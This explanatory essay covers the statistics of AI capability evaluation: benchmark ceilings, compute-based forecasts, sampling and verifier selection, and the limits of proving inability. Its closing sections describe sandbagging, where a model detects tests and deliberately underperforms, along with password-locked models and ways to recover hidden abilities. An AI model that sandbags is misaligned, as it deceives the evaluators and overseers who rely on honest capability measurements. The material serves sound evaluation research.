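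No realistic amount of testing in 2025 would have revealed a ceiling this high. GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in one run. Even if each doubling of the number of runs had added two more, reaching 40 would have taken about 130,000 runs. In practice, each doubling usually adds fewer problems than the last, as happened with GPT-5 on the easier tiers.

The corrections to the benchmark explain only a small part of the change. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* warned that a review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The June revision corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed seven, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. If all 19 were private and impossible to get right in their original form, 29 sound problems remained in October 2025, of which the models had solved at most 31%.

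In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models could solve less than 70% of the problems in FrontierMath's three easier tiers. It has since corrected 123 problems in those tiers and removed five, leaving 295. A model that solves nearly all of Tier 4 can very probably solve more than 70% of the easier problems, but that wouldn't refute the estimate, which was about the models available at the time. Checking it would require running GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent many more times on the corrected problems.

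The F(x)ⁿ rule shows why the old results say so little about the new model. Suppose n₁ attempts come from an old population of models with score distribution F₁, and n₂ come from a new population with distribution F₂. If the attempts are independent,

P(best ≤ x) = F₁(x)^n₁ × F₂(x)^n₂

Testing the old models can determine the first factor very precisely, but it gives no information about the second unless the two populations are related in a known way. OpenAI attributes GPT-6 Astra to years of research on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, so there is little reason to treat it as another draw from the 2025 population.

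The same caution applies to harder tests. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems 68 mathematical problems that were still open in August 2026, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%). This is a useful measurement of that model at that price, but later models could exceed it as quickly as they exceeded the 2025 results, so it may not hold as a ceiling for AI on open problems.

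### An upper edge that rises with compute

A ceiling might last longer if it accounted for how much computing power went into each model. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates how high the best models score for a given amount of pre-training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used while a model learns to predict text. Models with the same pre-training can score very differently because developers then improve them through post-training, for example by teaching them to follow instructions.

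They used about 5,000 existing results, mostly for open-weight models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, and tested about 2,000 more models themselves. The size of the new set is unclear because the text gives 2,400 models but a table by model family adds up to 1,346.

For each benchmark, they fit an S-shaped curve to the 98th percentile of scores, the level that 2% of models exceed. With C for pre-training compute, the curve is

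q(C) = y₀ + L / (1 + e^−(a + b·log₁₀ C))

The score starts near y₀ at low compute and levels off at y₀ + L, which can't exceed 100%. The slope b can't be negative, so the curve never falls as compute increases.

An ordinary least-squares fit would run through the middle of the data. Zhang and colleagues instead use quantile regression, which penalises misses above and below the curve differently. A model that scores r above the curve adds 0.98r to the total penalty, and one that scores r below adds only 0.02r. Raising the curve slightly saves 0.98 for every model above it and costs 0.02 for every model below. The two effects balance when 2% of the models are above. (The actual calculation uses a slightly smoothed version of this penalty.)

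Zhang and colleagues give several reasons for not fitting the maximum. The highest score tends to rise with the number of models tested, so a level of compute with many models would look better than one with few, even if the models were equally good. A percentile curve can also be checked against later data, since it predicts that 2% of new models will exceed it. And a single odd model can determine the maximum. One model built on Llama 3.2 1B, with "Benchmaxx" in its name, scored 83% on the reasoning test BBH and 48% on the hardest problems in MATH. The next-best models with the same base scored 36% and 8%. The researchers didn't investigate the cause, but suspect that a genuine improvement would have shown up in other people's models too.

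These are good reasons if the question is what a competent team can expect to achieve. But for assessing the risk from open-weight models, a real outlier would matter most, because an attacker can download the single best model. The 98th percentile largely ignores it.

A percentile also depends on who publishes models. Suppose that, of 1,000 models at a given level of compute, 40 come from skilled teams and score far above the rest. The 98th percentile lies in the middle of the skilled group. If hobbyists upload another 1,000 weak models, the percentile drops to the bottom of that group, even though no model has become worse.

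At high compute, there may be too few models to tell the percentile from the maximum. The base models that Zhang and colleagues list for the period up to June 2024 account for 436 models. Only 38 of these build on Llama 3 70B or Qwen2 72B, the two base models with the most compute. Two percent of 38 is less than one model, so the curve's height there depends on one or two strong results and on the assumed S-shape.

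### The test on later releases

Zhang and colleagues divided the leaderboard models into four periods, the first ending in June 2024 and the others covering one quarter each up to March 2025. They fitted the curve to one period and counted how many models in the next period exceeded it. They compared the periods only within the range of compute that both covered, so the test doesn't include models larger than those used to fit the curve.

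| Benchmark | Subject | Estimated 98th percentile at 10²⁴ FLOP | Error in the share of later models below the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 82.8% | Somewhat larger at first |
| BBH | Mixed reasoning | 70.0% | Within 2 points |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge | 56.3% | Within 2 points |
| MATH, level 5 | Competition mathematics | 53.9% | Largest, especially at first |
| MUSR | Reasoning about stories | 53.5% | Within 2 points |
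| GPQA | Science | 42.4% | Within 2 points |

The 2-point result is weaker than it looks because the test is good at detecting ceilings that are too low but can hardly detect ones that are too high. The target is 98% of models below the curve, and no more than 100% can fall below it, so a curve that is far too high misses the target by only 2 points. A flat line at a score of 100% would have an error of exactly 2 points on every benchmark, slightly better than the average of 2.2 for the fitted curves.

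The quantile-regression penalty does detect them. On later models, the S-curve's average penalty was 0.0049, compared with 0.0062 for the best flat line fitted to the earlier period. A flat line at 100% would have a penalty of about 0.012 if the average model scored 40%. So compute helps predict the upper edge, at least one quarter ahead.

Mathematics was the main exception. More new models than expected exceeded the curve, and the upper edge kept rising. Zhang and colleagues also compared the curve from early 2025 with models released up to March 2026. Some new models exceeded the curve on MATH, mostly at high compute, but it stayed above the best new scores on the other benchmarks.

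No new model exceeded the curve, which is reassuring if the curve is used as a ceiling. But if it marked the 98th percentile, about 27 of the 1,346 new models should have exceeded it on each benchmark. Either the curve was too high or the new models were a weaker group. Most of the new models in the table by family are built on small base models, so they are also a poor guide to the strongest systems.

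Post-training may explain why the ceiling rose in mathematics. It raised scores most on MATH and IFEval, the two benchmarks where the curve transferred least well, and much less on the other four. Pre-training compute doesn't measure improvements in post-training, so a ceiling based on it should fail first where post-training matters most. Some of the rise on MATH could instead come from models that had seen the test problems. Zhang and colleagues found no clear sign of such contamination on another mathematics test, AIME 2025, but their method uses a set of MATH problems as its baseline, so it can't rule out contamination on MATH itself.

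The ceiling is much less stable when model size is held fixed instead of training compute. For models with 13 billion parameters, Zhang and colleagues estimate that the 98th-percentile score rose from 3% to 94% on MATH and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro between the earliest and latest dates in their data. Newer models of a given size usually train on more text, which takes more compute, so these figures are consistent with a stable MMLU-Pro curve at fixed compute.

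Zhang and colleagues suggest refitting the curve when too many new models exceed it. Testing a well-chosen set of models gave nearly the same curves with about 20% of the full testing budget. But evaluators can be late to notice that the curve needs refitting. To have an 80% chance of noticing that the share of models above the curve had doubled from 2% to 4%, an evaluator would need about 450 new models, far more than the leading developers together release in a year.

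### Forecasts for two levels of elicitation

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues tried to predict the upper end directly in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (February 2025). They made separate forecasts for a simple scaffold and for the best public ones because the scaffold can greatly affect a model's score. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the issues with their simple scaffold and 62.2% with the best public scaffold known to use it.

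They fit a straight line to the Chatbot Arena ratings of record-setting models over time, then fit an S-curve that converts ratings into benchmark scores. They chose this method after testing six on 38 older models. For the leading models, its typical error was 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for predicting scores directly from release dates. Some of these tests involved predicting only two months ahead.

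| Benchmark | Simple scaffold, January 2026 | Best public scaffolds, January 2026 | Forecast date for 90%, simple scaffold | Forecast date for 90%, best scaffolds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | January 2028 | March 2026 |
| Cybench (hacking tasks) | 55% | 66% | June 2027 | December 2026 |

In these forecasts, the better scaffolds are equivalent to 22 months of progress on SWE-bench Verified and six months on Cybench. Pimpale and colleagues think the Cybench gap is smaller because people had put less work into scaffolds for it. The high forecast therefore reflects what people had achieved with the effort spent so far, and could rise with more effort.

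The 87% forecast was too high. The top score was 79.2% on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard that Xu and colleagues analysed, which includes the records set in 2025. The miss of about 8 points is close to the method's typical error in the earlier tests. It is also compatible with the stated uncertainty, since the 95% interval for reaching 90% ran from October 2025 to September 2027. The 54% forecast can't be checked against this leaderboard because it applies to a scaffold limited to 50 messages and 2 million tokens.

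Pimpale and colleagues expected their forecasts to be too low rather than too high. They had fitted their curves mostly to models from before reasoning models became common, and they warned that better use of computing time during a task could speed up progress. Progress may in fact have been faster than forecast without showing up in this score. Their S-curve assumes that a perfect model would reach 100%, but if some of the issues have faulty tests, as many FrontierMath problems had faulty answers, scores will level off below that.

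Forecasts based on only a few models can be very uncertain. Pimpale and colleagues used scores from eight leading models to forecast when AI agents would match the expert baseline on RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research. Their best guess was around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033.

### Can record scores be treated as extremes?

The best score to date can rise without any progress, which is one danger of applying extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, to a list of records. If every new model's score is a random draw from the same normal distribution, and people test ten models in the first year and 90 in the second, the expected record rises by about one standard deviation. A trend line through the records would slope upward only because people had tested more models.

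The number of records helps to distinguish progress from luck. If n models are independent draws from one unchanging population and there are no ties, each is equally likely to be the best. The newest therefore sets a record with probability 1/n, and the expected number of records, counting the first model, is

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n ≈ ln n + 0.58

This holds for any continuous distribution. For the 173 entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, the expected number of records is below six. Xu and colleagues counted 13 in 2025 alone. An unchanging population would need about 250,000 entries to average 13 records.

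So the entries were not random draws from one population. Better models surely explain part of this, but teams may also submit mainly when they expect to take the lead, which would produce extra records.

Extreme value theory can allow for steady progress. Suppose each model's score follows a Gumbel distribution whose centre rises by the same amount with every release, and let d be that rise divided by the distribution's scale. The chance that the nth model sets a record is then

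(1 − e^(−d)) / (1 − e^(−nd))

As d approaches zero, this becomes 1/n again. With d = 0.1, the chance levels off at about 9.5%, so roughly one release in ten sets a record as long as progress continues at the same rate.

But d has to be estimated from past releases, and nothing in the theory implies that it stays constant. On FrontierMath Tier 4, the best score rose by about 8 points between July and October 2025 and by about 85 over the following eleven months. The statistics of maxima could not have predicted that change in pace from the first three months of data.

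Developers also choose what to release, so a list of public models leaves out most of the failures. Successive models from one developer share data and methods, so their scores are correlated. Test conditions can change too. For example, the headline ARC-AGI-3 scores of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra came from different scaffolds.

Finally, a record can't rise past a test's maximum score. On Tier 4, the next model can beat GPT-6 Astra by only one problem, however much better it is. Scales without a fixed maximum, such as Arena ratings or METR's time horizon estimates, avoid this limit. But Arena ratings only compare a model with others in the same pool, so a forecast of next year's rating depends on models that don't exist yet.

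## Does a correct answer count if nobody can pick it out?

Pass@k, or coverage, counts a problem as solved if any of k answers is right, but most people can use only one. If a model gives 100 answers to a medical question and one of them is right, the patient gains nothing unless someone can tell which one it is. The accuracy of the submitted answer depends on how that answer is chosen as well as on the model, and can be far below coverage.

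The size of the gap varies a lot. In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) took 256 answers per problem from a very small model, Llama 3.2 1B, and submitted the most common one. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) compares coverage with selected accuracy for 16 answers per problem. Two other papers study how models choose among fixes for the software issues in SWE-bench Verified. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), one model scores three fixes, each written by a different model. In *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026), critic models filter eight fixes from GPT-5.4 nano, then compare them in pairs.

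| Test | Answers per task | One answer | Selected answer | At least one right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 256 | 27% | 45% | 88% |
| Formal geometry | 16 | | 38% | 69% |
| SWE-bench Verified, three models | 3 | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.4 nano | 8 | 67.0% | 76.4% | 79.0% |

In the last row, selection captures 78% of the possible gain over a single attempt, compared with 25% in the row above. Of the issues that GPT-5.4 nano's system still missed, 89% had no working fix among the eight, so better selection could have helped with only the other 11%. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports capturing about 70% of the possible gain on part of BrowseComp, a test of web research, with three attempts per question.

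More attempts can widen the gap, which in formal geometry grew from 22 points with eight answers to 31 with sixteen. Some of that coverage is worth little, though. A critic model working blind rejected the reasoning behind most of the correct answers it checked, so many may have been right by luck.

### When success is visible

Coverage and selected accuracy coincide when someone can recognise a right answer reliably. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives a formula for how errors by the verifier (whatever checks the answers) separate them. Suppose each answer is right with probability p, and the verifier accepts a right answer with probability t and a wrong one with probability f. If the answers are independent and the user submits one of the accepted answers at random, then

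P(submitted answer is right) = (a/s) × [1 − (1 − s)ⁿ], where a = tp and s = tp + f(1 − p)

The part in square brackets is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one answer, which approaches 100% as n grows. The ratio a/s is the share of accepted answers that are right. It doesn't depend on n, so it is a ceiling that more attempts can't raise.

A proof checker has an f of practically zero, so the ceiling is 100% and the formula becomes the one for pass@k with a slightly lower success rate. Coverage is likewise the right measure for a network intruder, who can see which attack works, as long as failed attempts don't set off an alarm. It is also the more cautious measure where verifiers may improve, since a better verifier can raise selected accuracy without any change to the model.

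A verifier's small error rates matter most on hard tasks. If a verifier accepts 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, and the model is right 10% of the time, an accepted answer has a 68% chance of being right, however many attempts the model makes. If the model is right 1% of the time, that ceiling falls to 16%, even though 500 attempts would include a right answer 99% of the time. The perfect judge in Fowler and colleagues' calculation has no such ceiling.

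A fixed set of tests can also become less reliable as models get stronger. Iyengar compared the original tests for HumanEval, a set of programming problems, with a stricter version. The original tests accepted 1.5% of wrong programs from the old model Vicuna-7B but 31% of those from GPT-4o, probably because GPT-4o's wrong programs were closer to being right. Reward models, which score answers, also accepted more of a stronger model's mistakes when the passing score was fixed. Resetting the passing score for each model removed this effect, but a test suite that only passes or fails a program has no passing score to adjust.

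A verifier can even lower the success rate. On SWE-bench Verified, a single attempt by one agent succeeded 32.5% of the time. Discarding fixes that a verifier scored below 0.5 reduced this to 25.1%, because some of the discarded fixes worked and there was no second attempt to replace them.

Adding more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Iyengar used public verdicts from eight language models on answers to MATH-500, and a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the models. Taking the majority of nine verdicts instead of a single verdict raised the acceptance of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5% and of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, so the accuracy of the selected answers hardly changed. On the science test GPQA, the extra verdicts raised that accuracy by 4.8 points with 64 answers per question. A tester can find out whether extra verdicts will help by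 checking a small sample of answers first. Iyengar's method came within 0.8 points of the best possible plan.

### Majority votes

When there is no verifier, people often sample many answers from a model and submit the most common one. Bay and Yearick prove that as the number of answers grows, this method's accuracy approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right. They call this limit the modal ceiling.

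Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 40% of the time and the same wrong answer the other 60%. With 11 attempts, the right answer appears at least once 99.6% of the time but wins a vote among the attempts only 25% of the time. With 101 attempts, it wins 2% of the time. If the wrong answers were instead spread over six values at 10% each, the right answer would win almost every vote over many attempts.

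On MATH-500, voting accuracy levelled off at 45% after about 64 answers per problem. The model got more than half its answers right on only 20% of the problems, so in most of its successful votes, the correct answer won only because the wrong answers were split among several alternatives. The larger Llama 3 8B reached 87% by voting on grade-school problems, with coverage (the share of problems with at least one correct answer) of 100%. On the harder MATH problems, Iyengar found that its voting accuracy stayed near 43% while coverage reached 98%.

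*ARBITER* (Cai, Kulik and Choudhury, 2026) tries to recover correct answers that lost the vote. The method asks the model to solve the question again under competing interpretations, and overrules the vote only if the new evidence outweighs it. On high-school mathematics from MMLU, it raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from about 78% to 82%, which is 22% of the possible gain. Simpler approaches, such as asking the model to review its own answers, often did more harm than good. The questions are multiple-choice, so lucky guesses probably inflate the possible gain.

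Researchers often attribute the limits of voting to correlated errors. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a report on a mathematics competition, applies the Kish formula to votes. With a correlation of 0.3, eight attempts count as only 2.6 independent ones. Trying to reduce the correlation by giving each attempt a different strategy, such as working backwards, didn't help.

Bay and Yearick's measurements of one model's repeated attempts suggest a different explanation for why voting fails. Across a whole benchmark, two attempts at the same problem tend to succeed or fail together because some problems are easier than others. On any one problem, the correlation between attempts was practically zero (0.0007). The attempts were already independent, so the vote failed wherever the most common answer was wrong. A prompt can fix this only by changing which answer is most common.

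The correlation between attempts at the same problem does matter for measuring a benchmark average. It was between 0.41 and 0.61 in Brown and colleagues' data, so even 10,000 attempts at one problem measure the average only about as precisely as one attempt at each of two problems. A tester who wants a more precise average should add problems rather than attempts.

Different models share errors too. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, had 28 models judge whether claims, solutions and programs were correct. In their theory, each verdict depends on a hidden score that is partly common to all the judges. If each judge is right with probability p and the hidden scores have correlation ρ, the error of an unlimited majority is

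Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ)

For different families of open models, the correlation averaged about 0.6. At that level, an infinitely large committee of judges who are each wrong 20% of the time would still be wrong 14% of the time. Asking the same model three times was nearly useless because it usually repeated its verdict.

Two other studies estimate how many independent judges would provide as much evidence as a real panel. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that nine judges are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, but if their errors had been independent, this would be expected on less than one item. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate that ten judges are equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. They found even stronger correlations among the most accurate frontier models, including models from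 different companies. Unanimous agreement among the best models is therefore weaker evidence than it seems.

### The best right answer against the best wrong one

Best-of-n selection submits the highest-scoring of n answers instead of the most common one. In Yano and colleagues' analysis, about np of the answers are right and n(1 − p) are wrong, where p is the probability that any one answer is right. The submitted answer is right only if the highest-scoring right answer outscores every wrong one.

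With two answers, this is easy to calculate. Let q be the chance that a right answer outscores a wrong one. The submitted answer is right if both answers are right, or if only one is and it scores higher:

accuracy of best-of-2 = p² + 2p(1 − p)q

This is higher than p whenever q is more than half, so a second answer helps if the scorer is better than a coin toss.

For large n, only the highest scores matter. If the scores of right answers are normal with mean μc and standard deviation σc, the best of them grows roughly like μc + σc√(2 ln n). The same holds for wrong answers, with μw and σw. The difference between the means stays fixed, while the effect of the difference in spread keeps growing. This produces four patterns:

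| Scores of right answers, compared with wrong ones | Accuracy as n grows | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Higher mean, larger spread | Rises | 100% |
| Lower mean, larger spread | Falls, then rises | 100% |
| Higher mean, smaller spread | Rises, then falls | 0% |
| Lower mean, smaller spread | Falls | 0% |

If the spreads are equal, the higher mean wins. The third pattern is the treacherous one, because small tests show accuracy improving. Yano and colleagues call it reward hacking and estimate its turning point by setting the two maxima equal:

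n* = exp[(μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²)]

If right answers have a mean advantage of 1 and a spread disadvantage of 0.5, n* is e², or about 7. If the spread disadvantage is 0.25, n* is e⁸, or about 3,000. Halving the spread disadvantage quadruples the exponent.

The formula is only a rough guide. It ignores p and uses the √(2 ln n) rule, which is inaccurate for small n. As Yano and colleagues note, it estimates where the best wrong score catches up, which is not exactly where accuracy peaks. The exact accuracy is np times the average of H(Y)ⁿ⁻¹, where Y is the score of a random right answer and H(y) is the share of all answers that score y or less. Suppose half of all answers are right and σc is 1:

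| Answers | At least one right | Submitted answer right, σw = 1.5 | Submitted answer right, σw = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 97% | 65% | 70% |
| 30 | Over 99.99% | 56% | 74% |
| 100 | Over 99.99% | 45% | 73% |
| 3,000 | Over 99.99% | 12% | 63% |

In the first case, accuracy peaks at five answers, close to the formula's seven. In the second, it peaks at around 30, and someone who relied on the formula and drew 3,000 answers would lose 11 points of accuracy.

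Yano and colleagues scored Brown and colleagues' sets of 10,000 answers with six reward models and listed average scores for 18 combinations of reward model and answer set. Right answers had the higher mean in all 18, and wrong answers had the larger spread in 16. The turning point depends heavily on the reward model. For the same Llama 3 8B answers to MATH problems, the averages imply a turning point of about 4 for the reward model RAMO and about 25,000 for Skywork's 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. These estimates are crude because they apply the formula to averages over many problems.

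The conditions for accuracy to eventually fall as the number of answers grows held in 71% of individual cases, but this figure overstates the practical danger. With the Skywork model, overall accuracy rose from 33% with 32 answers to 39% with 8,192. Either accuracy in most of those cases starts to fall only beyond 8,192 answers, or normal curves fit the highest scores poorly. In the cases where reward hacking did occur, accuracy fell from 16% to 5% over the same range.

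To avoid this decline, Yano and colleagues fit two normal curves to the scores, treat the group with the higher mean as the right answers, and stop sampling once the estimated turning point has passed. With the Skywork model, this raised the figure from 5% to 9% and reduced computation by 28%, with almost no effect on overall accuracy.

Even if an imperfect scorer would eventually pick a right answer given enough samples, its errors slow the gains from sampling more. If scores are normally distributed, the chance that the scorer picks a wrong answer on a single task falls only roughly as a power of n, the number of sampled answers, while the chance that none of the answers is right falls exponentially.

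### What a small test shows about a large search

An evaluator who can check only best-of-8 may want to know how best-of-100 would perform. *The geometry of AI validation* (Fitas, 2026) shows how little evaluators can learn from the averages of small tests.

Suppose a model is right 50% of the time, and a scorer picks one of two independent answers. Both answers are right a quarter of the time, both are wrong a quarter of the time, and exactly one is right the remaining half. Best-of-2 accuracy therefore ranges from 25%, if the scorer always picks the wrong answer when the two differ, to 75%, if it always picks the right one. For best-of-10, the range is 0.1% to 99.9%. Testing more single answers would not narrow either range, because those tests don't measure how well the scorer chooses between right and wrong answers.

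Measuring accuracy at more values of n helps, but slowly. By Fitas's formula, knowing the exact accuracy for every n up to 10 can still leave best-of-100 accuracy anywhere between 13% and 87%. Singh and Singh found a similar gap when predicting pass@k from a few attempts per task.

Fitas also calculated the range for real data, using 100 programs that an 8-billion-parameter model wrote for each of 164 HumanEval+ problems. The scorer was a set of automatically generated tests, and a program counted as right if it passed a separate set of tests.

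| What the evaluator knows | Possible accuracy of best-of-100 | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Exact averages for n up to 8 | 19% to 99% | 72% |
| Exact averages for n up to 20 | 69% to 74% | 72% |
| Averages for n up to 20, with sampling error | 10% to 99.9% | 72% |

The range in the second row depends on knowing the averages exactly, which nobody does, and allowing for ordinary sampling error makes it almost as wide as it could be. The extremes require the chance of being right to rise and fall sharply as the score increases, which Fitas doesn't suggest is typical. The range would be much narrower if a higher score never meant a lower chance of being right and the chance changed smoothly. The first condition fails in the third pattern above, where the very highest scores belong mostly to wrong answers.

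An average can also rise while some tasks get worse. In the same data, going from one program to the best of 100 raised average accuracy from 54% to 72%. But accuracy fell by more than one percentage point on ten problems, and by 72 points on the worst of them.

Fitas proposes keeping each answer's score and a record of which answers are right, instead of only the averages. An evaluator can then concentrate on the answers that a large search would submit. The highest-scoring of 100 answers comes from the top 3% of scores 95% of the time, but an evaluator who checks answers at random makes only 3% of the checks there. Fitas checks high-ranked answers more often and gives each one less weight to correct for this. The same checked answers can be used for every n up to 100. With 500 checks, the estimates for the smaller model were within 6 points at every n 95% of the time, down from 14 points.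 For a larger model, the margin fell from 8 points to 5.

Fitas also proves that, for a fixed acceptable error, the number of answers to check for correctness grows with the logarithm of n, while the number to generate and score grows in proportion to n. Going from best-of-100 to best-of-10,000 therefore takes about twice as many checks but 100 times as many answers. Choosing cleverly which answers to check can't improve on these rates. Halving the error takes four times as many checks and answers. These results assume independent answers, an unchanging scorer, a known score distribution, and checks that are always right. The last assumption is hardest to meet on tasks without a reliable verifier, where the evaluator may have to pay an expert for every check.

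## Can testing show that a model cannot do something?

One success proves that a model can do a task, as long as the check is sound and a lucky guess is very unlikely, but a failure shows only that one attempt with one configuration didn't work. Safety arguments still often rely on failures, because a developer who wants to release a model without extra safeguards has to argue that it can't do something dangerous.

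### What 300 failures rule out

Suppose a tester runs one configuration 300 times on a task and it fails every time. As with untried prompts, setting the chance of this result to 5% gives a 95% upper limit, here on the success rate p of a single attempt:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/300 ≈ 3/300 = 1%

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n failures and no successes, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is about 3/n.

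A limit of 1% per attempt sounds reassuring, but at that rate 1,000 attempts would almost surely include a success. In general, the highest chance of success in k attempts that n failures leave open is 1 − 0.05^(k/n):

| Failures in the test | Upper limit per attempt | Upper limit for 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 99.995% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 95% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 26% |
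| 60,000 | 0.005% | 5% |

A test with only as many attempts as the attack therefore rules out very little. To keep the upper limit on the attacker's chance of success at 5%, the tester has to make about 60 times as many attempts as the attacker will. For an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts, that means 60,000 test runs. At $10 each, the price of one of AISI's longest hacking runs, they would cost $600,000 for one task and one configuration. Methods for estimating rare successes can need far fewer runs, but they add assumptions.

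The attempts also have to be independent. If a broken tool spoils every run, 300 failures provide no more evidence than one. And 300 failed attempts at 300 different tasks put an upper bound only on the average success rate across such tasks, so the model might still solve 1% of them every time.

### The case against upper limits

In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that evaluations can't establish upper limits on a model's capability. They say testers have no principled way to tell whether they have got the best out of a model, and that better tools or further training may turn its failures into successes. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI.

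The main example is GPT-4 Turbo on CyberSecEval 2, a set of hacking tests. The model at first exploited 5% of the buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error. With a new scaffold called Project Naptime, it exploited 71% in one attempt and 100% in several. A confidence interval around the original 5% would have applied only to the original scaffold.

They also point out that a model can learn while it works. A model that narrowly fails every component of an attack might learn the missing skill while attempting the whole attack, so separate tests of the components could make it look safe.

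Developers often look for easier "precursor" skills, which should appear in earlier models and warn of a dangerous skill. Barnett and Thiergart reply that the two skills might appear together, or so close together that no round of testing falls between them. A better scaffold could also improve both at once.

The GPT-4 Turbo example shows that a weak setup can hide a capability, but not that a large gap remains after a serious effort. METR's work on GPT-4's scaffold in 2024 gained only 8 points. However, simple scaffolds more than tripled Claude Opus 5's official score on ARC-AGI-3, so the gap can still be large for a recent model. Failure after a long and varied search is some evidence of inability, but nobody knows how to quantify it.

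### Limits for a particular attacker

A decision about misuse only requires a limit on what certain people could get the model to do with their skill, money and access, not on everything it could ever do. The developer can hire testers to stand in for those people. If a hundred skilled testers working full time can't get the model's help with an attack in any useful way, a handful of amateurs probably can't either.

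Barnett and Thiergart accept this in principle. Testers can have advantages that attackers lack, such as a version of the model without safety training or permission to fine-tune it. But they think current tests are very likely to miss important ways a model could cause harm. An attacker who steals the weights gains most of the testers' advantages, and testers can't know whether they match an intelligence agency whose abilities are secret.

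Testers have to search better than all the attackers combined, which is harder than searching better than any one of them. Suppose 1,000 amateurs each independently have a one in 1,000 chance of finding a prompt that gets the model to do the task. There is a 63% chance that at least one of them finds it. A team that searches as well as ten amateurs would have only a 1% chance.

Such a limit also becomes outdated as scaffolds and other methods improve, so the developer has to repeat the test. Repeating it works while the weights stay on the developer's servers, because the developer can still restrict the model. Once the weights are public, the testers would have to match the results of everyone who will ever work on them, including people with tools that don't exist yet.

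The testers' skill is the wrong comparison if the danger comes from a model acting on its own. Barnett and Thiergart argue that such a model might use abilities no human tester had managed to bring out.

### What a finite test can certify

Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026), in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, work out when a limited number of questions can support a claim about a whole family of tasks. Claims about average performance are easy to support, because results on tasks drawn at random from a fixed source predict average performance on other tasks from that source, however the model works internally. The rule of three is a guarantee of this kind.

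A model may also have to perform well in many settings, such as different hospitals or programming languages. If the settings have no tasks in common, the tester can do little better than test each one separately, so 100 settings take about 100 times as many tests as one. If their tasks overlap, the tester can draw from a shared pool and reweight the results for each setting, as in importance sampling. For m settings, the number of tests is then of order

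(1 + V) · ln(m/δ) / ε²

Here ε is the acceptable error, δ is the acceptable chance of exceeding it in any setting, and V measures how far the settings differ from the best shared pool. If each setting draws evenly from half of a common pool, V is at most 1. In that case, with δ at 5%, the formula gives about five times as many tests for 100 settings as for one.

Claims that a model always or never does something are much harder to certify. Suppose there are 2⁴⁰ possible questions, about a trillion, and a model succeeds only on a randomly placed block of 2,001 consecutive questions. A tester who asks 137 million questions has at most a one in four chance of hitting the block. If every question misses, the tester sees the same results as for a model that never succeeds.

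Assuming the model is simple doesn't help, because a program can check whether a number lies inside the block with only two comparisons. Wu and colleagues describe the block as hidden errors in an otherwise perfect model, but the mathematics is the same for hidden successes.

The proof concerns the worst model a tester could face, and most models may be nothing like it. Some kinds of structure in a model's abilities rule out this worst case. For example, if the tester knew that any hidden ability would show up on half of all questions, a few randomly chosen questions would reveal it. But the tester has to know this from something other than the test results.

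### When the model holds back

A sandbagging model is close to that worst case. If it detects a test and deliberately underperforms, its scores in testing and in real use come from different distributions, just as the scores of old and new models do. Extrapolating the tail of the test scores then predicts the best score in further testing, but not in real use.

The methods for estimating rare successes can still help if some wordings make a sandbagging model try harder, but they fail if it holds back consistently. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), sandbagging was harder to detect in models that had learned to imitate a real weaker model, and harder still when they imitated its probabilities as well as its answers. If the imitation were perfect, extrapolating from the test results would accurately estimate the weaker model's capability rather than that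 of the model being tested.

A model can sandbag without scheming. Taylor and colleagues list other possible causes, such as a failed attempt to remove dangerous knowledge, training that stops a model from refusing openly but not from quietly underperforming, or a developer who wants to fool the testers.

### Recovering hidden abilities

Researchers study this problem with models they have trained to underperform. A password-locked model answers well when the prompt contains a secret string and badly when it doesn't. Researchers can measure the hidden ability with the password, then find out how much of it someone can recover without the password. A tester who tried a million random eight-letter passwords would have about one chance in 200,000 of finding the right one.

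Wu and colleagues' impossibility result covers testers who can only ask questions, but a tester with access to the weights can also change the model. Greenblatt and colleagues tested fine-tuning on password-locked models in 2024. Fine-tuning is now the most widely adopted method, according to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), and can recover a hidden ability from a few correct demonstrations.

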